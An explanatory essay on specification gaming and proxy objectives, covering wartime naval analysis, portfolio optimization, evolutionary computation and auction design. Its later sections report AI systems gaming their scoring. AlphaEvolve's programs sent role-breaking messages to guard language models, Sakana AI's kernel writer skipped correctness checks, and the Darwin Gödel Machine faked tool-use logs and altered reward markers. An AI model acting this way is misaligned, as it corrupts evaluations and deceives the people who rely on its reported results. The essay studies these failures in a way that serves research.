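During the Second World War, Britain fitted some merchant ships with anti-aircraft guns to protect them in the Mediterranean. The guns were expensive and needed elsewhere, and they looked like a waste because they shot down the attacking aircraft in only about 4% of attacks. After nearly a year of argument, analysts compared what happened to ships that fired with what happened to ships that didn't. Gunfire had made the bombing much less accurate, and ships that fired were less than half as likely to sink. Britain kept the guns on the ships because their purpose was to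 prevent sinkings.

The comparison is imperfect because a ship that did not fire may have been taken by surprise, and so might have suffered more even if it had fired. Still, the new measure was much closer to what the navy wanted than the old one.

Equipment could also look worse on a broader measure. Anti-torpedo nets stopped 85% of one type of German torpedo and 20% of another, and covered three-quarters of a ship's length. Given the mix of torpedoes in use, they should have protected a ship from about 44% of hits. By the time analysts reviewed the results, Britain and its allies had fitted nets to about 600 ships, and submarines had torpedoed 25 of them. Only ten of those 25 were known to have had their nets out. The analysts estimated that the nets had saved the equivalent of three or four ships and their cargoes, but fitting them had cost about twice what those ships and cargoes were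 worth. They recommended fitting no more nets.

In both cases the first measure described how well the equipment worked (aircraft destroyed, torpedoes stopped) and the second described what the navy gained from it. These faults arose without a powerful optimizer. They were also harder to notice than Dantzig's, because a gun that rarely hits anything or a ship with a net doesn't look like a mistake in the objective. The analysts needed records of what had happened to the ships to find them.

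### Portfolios built on estimates

Investment offers a harder test, because the objective depends on quantities that nobody knows exactly. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz proposed choosing the share $w_j$ of wealth to put in each asset so as to maximize

$$w^\top\mu - \frac{\gamma}{2}\, w^\top\Sigma\, w ,$$

where $\mu$ holds the assets' expected returns, $\Sigma$ describes how much the returns vary and move together, and $\gamma$ is the investor's dislike of risk. A computer solves this exactly. But the investor has to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from past returns, so the score that the solver maximizes is a proxy with errors in it.

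Michaud's *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* (1989) argued that Markowitz optimization tends to magnify errors in its inputs, and that without constraints it can do worse than putting equal amounts in every asset. *Efficient Asset Management* (1998) describes the process as "a molehill of garbage in, a mountain of garbage out".

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal's *1/N* (2006), a draft of a paper they published three years later, gives an example of how a small estimation error can distort a portfolio. Two assets each have an expected return of 8% and a volatility (standard deviation) of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is split equally between them. But if the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the calculated weights change drastically. When volatilities are equal, the ideal holding of each asset is proportional to its expected return minus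 the correlation times the other's. That gives $9 - 0.99\times 8 = 1.08$ for the first and $8 - 0.99\times 9 = -0.91$ for the second. Scaled to add up to 100%, the weights are 635% and −535%. For every \$100 invested, the investor would have to borrow and sell \$535 of the second asset to buy \$635 of the first.

The solver's figures imply an expected return of about 14% for this portfolio. Its true expected return is still 8%, and its volatility is about 26% instead of 20%. The damage depends on how correlated the assets are. At a correlation of 0.5, the same mistake would give weights of 59% and 41%, which is almost harmless. A ban on negative weights would also prevent most of the damage, because the solver would put everything in the first asset and the volatility would be 20%.

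This helps explain why practitioners disagree about how serious the problem is. Michaud's *Comment on* Kritzman (2019) replies to a 2006 paper that had called error maximization "hype" based on two example portfolios. Like the 2006 paper, *Error Maximization*, a chapter in a guide for practitioners, treats the hypersensitivity of optimized portfolios as a fallacy. Examples can support either side because the result depends on the correlations and on which weights the investor allows.

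The fullest evidence comes from real returns. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 models, including several designed to cope with estimation error, with equal weighting on seven sets of monthly data. For the main comparison they estimated each model from the previous 120 months, held the resulting portfolio for the next month, then moved forward a month and repeated the process. One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the safe rate divided by its standard deviation. The 2006 draft gives these monthly ratios for the basic Markowitz model:

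| Data | Optimized with hindsight | Optimized on past data | Equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industry sectors (S&P) | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International share indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US shares grouped by size and value, with four market factors | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

With perfect knowledge of the whole period, optimization would have at least doubled the ratio in two of these rows. With estimates, it did worse than equal weighting in every row. None of the 14 models consistently beat equal weighting. The optimizer's curse means only that the chosen option turns out worse than estimated, but here the solver chose portfolios that were also worse than the simple alternative. In one dataset the weights ranged from about −3.8 million per cent to nearly +1 million per cent.

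DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data the basic model would need. With 25 assets it was about 3,000 months, or 250 years, and with 50 assets more than 6,000 months. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, derive similar numbers from a formula. If $N$ is the number of assets, $T$ the number of months of data and $S$ the best possible Sharpe ratio, then for large $N$ and $T$ the optimized portfolio achieves roughly this fraction of $S$:

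$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - N/T}{1 + (N/T)/S^2}} .$$

With their monthly value of $S$, about 0.144, and ten years of data, the formula gives 56% for 5 assets, 27% for 25 and 17% for 50. More assets give the solver more combinations to choose from, but also more estimates that may be wrong. Unless the extra assets raise $S$ considerably, the investor ends up worse off. More data raises the fraction. With 25 assets and 3,205 months, it reaches 85%, the figure Yuan and Zhou assume for equal weighting. The solver is exact in all these cases, but the quality of its inputs relative to the number of options changes.

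Optimizers have a better record on newer data. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the comparison with returns up to 2023 and subtracted trading costs. They again found no strategy that consistently beat equal weighting, but more strategies beat it on some datasets than in the original study. On the dataset in the last row of the table, the basic Markowitz model now achieved a Sharpe ratio of 0.42, against 0.19 for equal weighting. On US industries, the ratios were 0.06 and 0.22. The Markowitz model's advantage on the first dataset also depended on the measure. Measured by the certain return an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio, the same Markowitz portfolio was worth 0.34% a month and equal weighting 0.80%.

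Most repairs restrict the solver or make it more cautious. In the 2006 comparison, models that tried to account for estimation error but allowed negative weights did much worse than any model that banned them. Another approach, robust optimization, chooses the portfolio that does best under the worst returns within some range of the estimates, and the designer has to specify that range. Cornuéjols, Elçi and Patil (2024), in *Addressing Estimation Errors on Expected Asset Returns through Robust Portfolio Optimization*, treat that choice as an important problem and prove that good settings exist, but an investor must still find them without knowing the true returns.

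### Boston's school timetable

The diets and portfolios each had one intended objective, but public timetables have to serve people who want different things. In 2017 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a program to plan bus routes for Boston's public schools. The district adopted the routes and ran fewer buses. The researchers then helped it choose new school starting times. The aims included later starts for teenagers, earlier finishes for young children and cheaper transport, which depends on staggering school hours so that one bus can serve several schools.

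The school committee approved the policy unanimously in December 2017, and the district announced the new times. Many elementary schools would have started much earlier. Parents objected that they could not rearrange work and child care around such times, and that young children would have to get up too early and finish in the early afternoon. The district withdrew the timetable before the end of the month.

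Part of the trouble in Boston looks like an ordinary omission. Families had built their lives around the existing school times, and a program can include a penalty for large changes. But such a penalty favours families whose current times are convenient, and with a limited number of buses, a later start for one school often means an earlier start for another. If everyone accepts a repair once someone points out the fault, the objective was incomplete, but if the repair mainly changes who loses, people disagree about the objective and better drafting can't settle it. Boston seems to have had both problems, and the disagreement was probably the larger one. A stronger solver could have found a timetable with somewhat better trade-offs, but it could not have decided which families should get priority.

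The bus routes did not have this difficulty, because nearly everyone wants children to arrive on time with fewer buses, and the program could count both the buses and the minutes. Airlines, factories and delivery companies solve similar scheduling and routing problems every day, mostly without attracting attention. Nobody seems to have counted how many of these programs had to be fixed before they worked. A simple objective, sinking more submarines, also worked well in the Second World War. British aircraft were dropping depth charges set to explode 50 feet down, although about half of the submarines they attacked were still at least partly on the surface. Analysts calculated that a setting of 25 feet would sink more of them, and within months of the change the attacks became more than twice as effective.

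### Rough and exact solvers

Stigler's problem allows a direct comparison between a rough method and an exact one, because the objective and the data stayed the same. The exact method cut the cost by 0.6%, and the diet was about as unappealing as before. The objective was already incomplete under the rough method, and solving it exactly did almost no further harm. An exact solution also rules out the possibility that a better search would find a palatable diet, so the designer knows that the model itself has to change.

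In the portfolio studies, optimization did additional harm. An investor who divided money equally lost little to wrong estimates of return, because equal weighting doesn't use them. The exact solver searched for the combination that scored best under those estimates, so errors of a percentage point could produce enormous bets. Stigler's rough answer, by contrast, was already close to the best available score, which left exact search little to exploit. It had much more to exploit in portfolios, at least when negative weights were allowed.

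The ban also made the remaining faults harder to see. A weight of 635% is obviously suspicious, as are 200 bouillon cubes, but a portfolio with no negative weights looks reasonable. Yet using monthly returns on US industries going back to 1982, Gelmini and Uberti found that the Markowitz model with the ban had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.14, against 0.22 for equal weighting.

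## Evolutionary computation: what collections of surprising results show

An evolutionary algorithm can search where no exact solver exists, because it needs only a way to score candidates. It starts with a population of candidates, such as programs or robot designs, and a *fitness function* that gives each one a numerical score. It keeps the better-scoring candidates, copies them with small random changes, and scores the new population. Over many generations, the scores tend to rise. For example, a researcher who wants a robot that walks might score each design by how far it gets before falling. The fitness function is the proxy, and it is the only part of the process that represents what the researcher wants.

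Researchers in evolutionary computation have long swapped stories about surprising results. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked for first-hand accounts on the field's mailing lists. From 90 submissions, they chose 32 anecdotes representing the work of more than 50 researchers, and sorted them into four groups: fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing, bugs that the search exploited, valid results that exceeded the researchers' expectations, and results that resembled biology.

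### Repairs that held and repairs that failed

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks and scored them by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. Falling converted a tall body's potential energy into speed. After Sims gave each creature time to collapse before scoring began and fixed other faults, the creatures evolved many real ways of moving.

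Peter Krcah had a similar problem when he bred creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some scored well by being towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some scores rose almost tenfold, but these creatures weren't jumping either. Each had a heavy head on a long pole and toppled head first, which swung its foot up into the air. Krcah's fix changed which part of the body was measured but, unlike Sims's, didn't remove the energy stored in a tall creature's height.

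Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying programs cope with high mutation rates, and wanted to block any mutation that made them copy themselves faster. His system tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared. Ofria's first fix was to use random inputs like those in the normal environment. The programs then performed the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, so a mutant that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing. His second fix was to track copying rates in the normal environment and remove any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors. This worked, presumably because there was no longer a separate test to recognize.

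GenProg is an evolutionary system that repairs faulty software, and its fitness function counts how many tests a program passes. In one trial, the tests for a sorting program checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. Another experiment compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and all the other candidates received full marks. When researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Lehman and colleagues report that in every case the researchers eventually got working programs by changing the fitness function or banning certain behaviour.

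Errors in a simulator can have the same effect as errors in a fitness function. When Sims evolved swimming creatures, the simulator used a simple method to calculate movement, and its errors built up at high speed. Some creatures propelled themselves rapidly through the water by twitching small body parts very fast. Sims patched the simulator, and later creatures obeyed the laws of physics. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake an aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that rewarded low stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot. The search found a braking force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, which earned a perfect score.

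A group of physicists used evolutionary search to look for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, with their own well-tested model of the forces between the atoms as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, but the next results broke a different physical law, so they gave up and ended the collaboration.

### How many repairs were cheap

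Lehman and colleagues describe at least one attempted repair for twelve of the failures in their first two groups. The first reported repair worked in nine of these cases. Three of the nine are the GenProg failures, and the word "eventually" there may mean that some unsuccessful attempts went unreported. In the other three cases, Ofria succeeded at the second attempt, Krcah's first repair failed and the account stops there, and the physicists abandoned the project.

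Several of the successful repairs were small. In one experiment, neural networks were supposed to learn which objects were poisonous, but food and poison always appeared in alternation, so the networks learned to alternate between eating and not eating. Shuffling the order solved the problem. Most of these objectives were therefore easy to repair once somebody understood the fault, but finding it could take much longer, and the stories rarely include how long it took. A failed attempt in a simulation also wastes little more than computer time, so a researcher can learn from it and try again.

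The researchers often noticed a fault because the score was too good. Feldt became suspicious when nearly perfect braking appeared almost at once, and in the GenProg experiment with the deleted files, many perfect scores appeared suddenly. But a high score can also be genuine, so somebody has to examine the solution itself. Babak Hodjat's system produced a program that seemed to have too few rules to do its job. The experimenters expected a bug, but when they tested the program on every possible case, they found that it was correct.

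### What the collections leave out

In 2018, Victoria Krakovna, the lead author of the DeepMind post on specification gaming, began a broader list that covers evolutionary algorithms as well as reinforcement learning. She introduced it in the post *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which combines several older lists and invites readers to submit more cases. A behaviour qualifies only if it is clearly a hack and not merely a poor solution.

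That rule suits a list of illustrations, but it excludes most of the evidence needed to estimate a failure rate. A walking controller that performs slightly worse because its score was badly weighted would not qualify. Neither collection counts the projects in which the first fitness function worked. Lehman and colleagues suspect that evolution most often surprises researchers because of a gap between what they meant to select and what they did select, but this is a comparison among surprises and doesn't show how often such gaps occur across all attempts.

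The collection includes a success at specifying an objective. In the 1990s professional designers told Peter Bentley that evolution could not design even a table, partly because nobody could write a suitable fitness function. Bentley rewarded designs separately for features such as a flat top, stability under a load and low weight. The system produced several workable tables, and people used one of them for nearly two decades. Because the collection gathers surprising results, less surprising successes would have had little chance of being included.

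The collections also omit failures that nobody noticed. Marc Schoenauer's team used evolution to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions, with a standard criterion from geology as the fitness function. The team was delighted with the high scores until an expert looked at the layouts and saw chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks. If the layouts had been wrong but plausible, the error might have gone unnoticed.

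The collections also omit many failures that people did notice. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually treat these results as a nuisance, fix the bug and publish nothing about it. There were therefore certainly more failures than the record contains, but the number of unrecorded successes is also unknown, so the stories don't show how common failure is. They do show that failure can happen with very different kinds of objective, including a physicist's energy model and a programmer's tests, and with a search that understands neither.

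Whether a result counts as a failure can also depend on what the researchers need. One team searched for a six-legged robot's fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk without any foot touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped over and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues class this as a valid solution. A team that needed the robot to carry something on its back would have called the objective misspecified.

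### Evolution with a language model

Newer systems replace random changes with a language model that rewrites the better programs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues used one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, on 67 problems and set out to report every result, including those of brief attempts, in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution to 23 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most, which suggests that a usable score was often quick to write, at least for experts working on questions that already had a numerical answer.

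The mathematicians also encountered what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the scoring. It happened on the first problem they tried, which concerned how much a function overlaps with a shifted copy of itself. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the overlap numerically. The search always ended up with highly irregular functions that exploited the estimate and got impossibly high scores. The mathematicians now recommend allowing only simple step functions. This restriction worked on related problems, but they did not go back to test it on the first one.

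Another problem asks how few triangles a network can contain if it has a given share of all possible links. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each plotted as a point on a chart of links against triangles. The score was the area under straight lines joining the points, with smaller areas scoring better. But the curve of true minimums bulges upwards in places, so a straight line across a bulge runs below the curve, through combinations that no network can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points to cut off as much of the bulges as it could, and got a smaller area than the proven optimum. The mathematicians noticed because they already knew the right answer. They replaced the straight lines with a bound that never falls below the true curve, and the search then converged on the correct solution.

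Scoring that relies on another language model was harder to repair. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function and could pay to question a cheap language model that had access to it. The best programs phrased their questions so that the model revealed the function. Georgiev and colleagues stopped this by restricting the model to yes or no answers, but many of the answers were wrong, and the final program was less reliable than they had hoped.

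In a logic puzzle, AlphaEvolve scored higher by bypassing the puzzle than by solving it. Its programs questioned three guards, played by cheap language models, to find which door hid \$110. Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found questions that would always locate the money if the guards followed their rules. But the guards often misunderstood these convoluted questions, so the strategy earned only \$83 on average. Rewording the questions raised this to \$94. AlphaEvolve then tried messages designed to make the guards abandon their roles and tell the truth, and one earned the full \$110.

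### A speed-up that was partly false

In these mathematical cases the researchers caught the faults themselves, but in early 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI published results before anyone had noticed the fault. Its AI CUDA Engineer used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. The company reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a standard software library. Clark (2025) recounts in the newsletter *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had cheated the evaluation.

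Sakana AI confirmed, in a correction quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, that its system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the check for correct output. The system had also found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologized and said it had closed "many" of the loopholes. Its revised work, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, introduces a benchmark with more varied tests, because existing ones had loopholes and tested too narrow a range of conditions. The company should have taken an enormous speed-up as a warning, like Feldt's perfect landings, but it was also hoping for that result.

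### New faults, or old faults found faster

Most of the faults that these newer systems exploited have close counterparts in older work.

| Fault | Older evolutionary search | Search with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in a numerical approximation | Sims's twitching swimmers | AlphaEvolve's irregular functions |
| Checks that a candidate can disable or avoid | GenProg's deleted answer files | Sakana AI's kernels that skipped the correctness check |
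| Scoring on too narrow a set of cases | Food and poison in strict alternation | A tiling method scored only on square numbers |
| A judge that responds to persuasion | None in Lehman and colleagues' first two groups | AlphaEvolve's messages to the guards |

The tiling method came from a competition problem about covering a grid with rectangles. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a method that worked on grids of every size, but they scored the method only on sizes that were perfect squares. The resulting method produced the best possible tiling for all of those sizes but gave inconsistent results on others.

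Persuading the guards does look new. It required both a search that could write persuasive English and a scoring process that persuasion could affect. GenProg's tests did not have that weakness. Stronger search was only part of the cause, because researchers had also begun to use language models in the scoring. They could avoid this weakness by scoring with ordinary code or, for mathematical proofs, with a proof checker.

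Another Sakana AI system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrites its own code and keeps the changes that help. According to WinBuzzer's *Sakana AI Opens Lab For Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the system raised its score on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, from 20% to 50%. It also faked logs of its tool use and changed markers belonging to its reward function. Faking logs is more elaborate than deleting a file, but both interfere with the evidence the score depends on.

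Developers now treat some of these faults as routine. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, warns that the search may pursue one part of a score and ignore the others, break a rule because the gain in score exceeds the penalty, or exploit the evaluator. It advises users to adjust the score's weights, which may take two or three trial runs, and to check winning programs on data not used in the search. It also suggests hiding the scoring code from the language model and distrusting any program that finishes in microseconds, since it has probably memorized the answer. These precautions take little effort, but the guide gives no figures for how often they work.

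How quickly a model finds flaws in the scoring is harder to judge from case reports. Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap language model with an expensive one on a single problem, and the cheap one needed about twice as many calls to get good results. A better model might find flaws sooner for the same reason that it finds good solutions sooner, but their comparison doesn't test this because they did not count how often each model exploited the scoring.

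*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) measures how often reward hacking occurred in thousands of runs in which three leading models repeatedly tried to improve a program. The models could see one set of tests, and the researchers kept another set hidden. The visible score improved but the hidden one did not in 73.8% of attempts to speed up graphics-chip code and 46.8% of attempts on a benchmark of algorithm problems. The share rose from 26.4% after 10 optimization steps to 57.8% after 100. The researchers call all these cases reward hacking, but their measure would also include a program that was merely tuned too closely to the visible tests. Asking the models to criticize their own work lowered the rate on the graphics-chip tasks by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. It brought no consistent improvement on the algorithm problems, and in some settings it raised the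 rate.

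## Mechanism design: rules for participants who optimize in return

An evolutionary search optimizes whatever score a researcher gives it, but people and companies have their own objectives. A government that sells radio licences has to expect bidders to look for the most profitable strategy its rules allow. *Mechanism design* is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules that lead self-interested participants to produce the result the designer wants. The designer can't change what the participants want, but can decide how their actions determine who gets what and who pays.

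### Why truthful bidding wins

Suppose a government wants to give a licence to the company that values it most, but only each company knows its own value. If the highest bidder pays what it bid, every company has a reason to bid less than its value, and how much less depends on its guesses about rivals. Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, give the standard formula, in which each of $N$ bidders should bid $(N-1)/N$ of its value if the bidders don't mind risk and their values are spread evenly upwards from zero. With five bidders, a company that values the licence at \$100 should bid \$80.

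In 1961 the economist William Vickrey analysed a different rule. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The table shows the profit from three possible bids for a company that values the licence at \$100.

| Highest rival bid | Bids \$85 | Bids \$100 | Bids \$115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$80 | \$20 | \$20 | \$20 |
| \$90 | 0 | \$10 | \$10 |
| \$110 | 0 | 0 | −\$10 |
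| \$120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bidding \$100 is never worse than either alternative, and the same holds for any numbers. Let $v$ be what winning is worth to the company and $m$ the highest rival bid. If the company wins, it gains $v - m$, which does not depend on its own bid. Its bid determines only whether it wins, and it wants to win exactly when $m$ is below $v$. Bidding $v$ achieves this whatever the rivals do.

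Rules under which each participant does best by reporting its preferences truthfully are called *incentive-compatible*. They depend on participants optimizing well. Suppose company A values the licence at \$100, and company B values it at \$95 but mistakenly bids \$105. B wins, pays \$100 and loses \$5, even though A values the licence more. If both had bid optimally, A would have won and paid \$95. So under these rules, more capable participants make the designer's objective easier to achieve.

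### People in auctions and school matches

Kagel and Levin tested the rule on business and economics students, who kept their profits. With five bidders, 67.2% of bids were more than 5 cents above the bidder's value, 27.0% were within 5 cents of it and 5.7% were lower. With ten bidders, 57.9% were too high. The students had little chance to learn from this mistake, because winners lost money only about a quarter of the time and bidding too high otherwise seemed to help.

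The damage was smaller than these percentages suggest. On average, students bid a roughly fixed amount, about a dollar, above their values, which ranged up to \$28.30. If every bidder adds the same amount, the person with the highest value still wins but pays too much.

Open auctions with rising prices went better. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, offers an explanation. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at any point where a participant might depart from it, the best outcome of departing is no better than the worst outcome of continuing. Suppose the price has reached \$60 and the item is worth \$100 to a bidder. Leaving now earns nothing, and staying with a plan to leave at \$100 earns nothing at worst. In the sealed version, bidding \$100 is not obviously dominant, because it may earn nothing, while a bid of \$85 could earn almost \$100 if nobody else wants the item.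 To see that \$100 is the better bid, a bidder has to compare the two against each possible rival bid.

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, used published summaries of such experiments to reconstruct how much bidding improved. People's bids were off by about 9.3% of the average truthful bid in sealed auctions and by 3.5% in the open clock auction. Part of the improvement comes from wording. According to Shah and colleagues, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021), in *Obviousness around the clock*, found that people bid more truthfully in a sealed auction when the instructions described it as a clock auction.

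Truthful rules also exist for assigning school places. Under *deferred acceptance*, each student applies to their favourite school. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. This repeats until nobody is rejected. Because schools only hold places provisionally, a student who asks for an unlikely school first loses nothing at the next one. Boston's public schools once used a system in which a student who honestly listed an unlikely school first could lose a place at the next one, because it could fill up in the meantime. According to Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, this was a key argument for replacing the system.

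Some participants misreport their preferences even when a matching system is designed to make truthful ranking their best strategy. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2018 study of the system that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals, in which an appreciable share of applicants submitted rankings that conflicted with their own preferences. They did so even though the system is well known, their careers depended on the match, and the theorem behind it is sound.

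### Language models as bidders

Language models allow a more direct comparison of weaker and stronger participants under the same rule. Shah and colleagues had three copies of a model bid against each other for an item worth up to \$49 to each, and told each copy to maximize its expected profit. They measured how far bids in second-price auctions were from truthful bids, as a percentage of the average truthful bid.

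| Bidder | Average distance from the truthful bid |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, a small model | 54.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% |
| People (reconstructed from published results) | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model | 0.2% |

Unlike people, most of the models that erred bid too low. Zhu and colleagues asked older models to write a short plan before bidding, and the most common plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin. This strategy is sound when winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o included it in 66% of its plans under first-price rules and 68% under second-price rules, so it hardly responded to the payment rule.

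Four newer models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) missed the truthful bid by only 3 cents on average. But when the researchers described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to \$8.70. In many of its plans, it had mistaken the auction for a first-price auction and correctly derived the best strategy for that. The change in wording did not affect the two GPT-5 models.

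Designers can reduce such errors without changing the rules. Telling older models that a bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, cut their average error from \$3.20 to \$1.95. A similar sentence about rejections reduced the share of school pairs they ranked in the wrong order from 4.2% to 0.2%. But asking them to think about their opponents' bids made their own bids worse. Bidders in a second-price auction don't need to predict other bids, and the extra reasoning probably distracted them from the rule that mattered.

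These results support the idea that capability helps when the rules are incentive-compatible. The models differ in many ways besides strength, and each played only a small, fully described game. Still, the range from 55% to 0.2% is large and runs in the direction the theorem predicts.

### Auctions outside the theorem

New Zealand used sealed second-price tenders, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, when it began selling rights to radio spectrum around 1990. Radio Spectrum Management's *Radio Frequency Tender 2* gives the official results, which include three nationwide cellular bands. One sold for \$25.2 million and another for about \$11.2 million, but the third went to a Telecom-owned company for \$5,000. *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (Klemperer, 2002) mentions a New Zealand winner, presumably the same company, that bid NZ\$7 million and paid NZ\$5,000.

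Such a result is consistent with truthful bidding. The design wrongly assumed that a serious rival would be there to set the price, and the government had set no minimum, as McAfee points out in *Auction Design for the Real World*. The proof shows that the bidder with the highest value wins, but it does not guarantee any level of revenue, which the public also cared about. It also covers only one item sold alone. A company that wanted only one of several similar bands could not say so in separate sealed bids.

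The \$5,000 sale may make the whole programme look worse than it was. Crandall (1998), in *New Zealand Spectrum Policy*, found that the country's cellular licences had sold for prices very similar to those in American auctions, after adjusting for population. New Zealand nevertheless switched to simultaneous ascending auctions in 1996, according to Radio Spectrum Management's *About spectrum auctions*. In these auctions, bidders compete for all the lots over several rounds and can see how the prices are developing.

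Bidders can also use visible prices to signal to each other. In 1999 Germany sold ten blocks of spectrum in an auction where bidders could see each other's bids and each new bid had to be at least 10% above the last. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. Adding 10% to 18.18 gives almost exactly 20. Its rival T-Mobil understood this as an offer to share, bid 20 million on the first five blocks and left the others alone. The auction ended after two rounds, with each company holding half the spectrum at the same low price.

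Bidders can also use bids to threaten rivals. In an American auction of 1996–97, US West and McLeod were competing for lot 378, a licence in Rochester, Minnesota. Most bids were in whole thousands of dollars, but US West made two bids ending in the lot number, \$313,378 and \$62,378, for Iowa licences that McLeod had seemed certain to win. McLeod understood the threat and withdrew from Rochester. It then outbid US West in Iowa, so the threat cost US West nothing.

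Bidders in both auctions violated the assumption that they would act independently. Switzerland's sale of four mobile licences in November 2000 violated a different assumption, that the number of bidders is fixed. Weak companies saw that a strong rival could always outbid them in an ascending auction, and at least one gave up for that reason. The government also allowed last-minute agreements to bid jointly. In the final week the number of bidders fell from nine to four, one for each licence, and each paid the minimum price. The sale raised a thirtieth as much per person as Britain's and Germany's had.

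Other designers left gaps in their rules. When Turkey sold two telephone licences in 2000, it made the price of the first the minimum for the second. One company paid far more for the first licence than it would have been worth with a competitor in the market. Nobody would match that price for the second licence, so the company had no competitor. Australia let bidders for satellite television licences withdraw without a penalty. McAfee reports that a winning bid of A\$212 million turned into a final price of A\$117 million, and one of A\$177 million into A\$77 million.

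Klemperer concludes that discouraging collusion and attracting bidders matter more in practice than most of what auction theory studies, because the theory largely assumes a fixed group of independent bidders. One of his proposals is to end an ascending auction with a round of sealed bids, which gives a weaker company some chance of winning and makes signalling harder. But bidders in the last round pay what they bid, so they have to guess about their rivals again, and the designer gives up truthful bidding to get more competition.

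### California's electricity market

Many electricity markets pay every seller the same price, set by the most expensive offer needed to meet demand. This resembles the second-price rule, but a company with several power stations can set the price for all of them through its offer for one. Suppose it has ten stations, each producing 100 megawatts at a cost of \$30 per megawatt-hour. If all ten run and the price is \$50, its profit is \$20,000 an hour. If it shuts one down and the shortage raises the price to \$150, its profit from the other nine is \$108,000 an hour. The proof of truthful bidding doesn't apply here because it requires that a participant's own bid never set its price.

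Britain's electricity regulator believed that generators had learned to keep prices high without any explicit agreement. Klemperer notes that because the market is repeated so often, generators have many chances to signal to each other, punish each other and learn to cooperate.

California's electricity market, which opened in 1998, was especially vulnerable to sellers who could raise prices. Its large utilities had to buy most of their power at short notice, and the state had frozen the prices that most households paid, so consumers had no reason to use less when wholesale prices rose. Wholesale prices soared in the summer of 2000, blackouts followed, and the state's largest utility filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. Hot weather, a shortage of hydroelectric power and expensive natural gas all contributed, but the economists Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak attributed more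 than half of the increase in wholesale power costs between the summers of 1999 and 2000 to sellers' power over the price.

Traders also exploited the wording of the rules. The grid operator paid companies to schedule power in the direction that would relieve a congested line. In a scheme they called Death Star, Enron's traders scheduled power around a loop, and the company collected the payment without relieving any congestion. This was specification gaming by people who understood the intended objective.

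### Paying for what can be measured

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a version of the same problem that employers face when they can measure only part of a job. Suppose a teacher will willingly work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how the hours are divided between test preparation and encouraging curiosity. The value to pupils is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other, so an even split gives $20 \times 20 = 400$. If the school then adds a small bonus for test results, each hour moved to test preparation earns the teacher more money, so the teacher spends all 40 hours on it and the value to pupils falls to zero.

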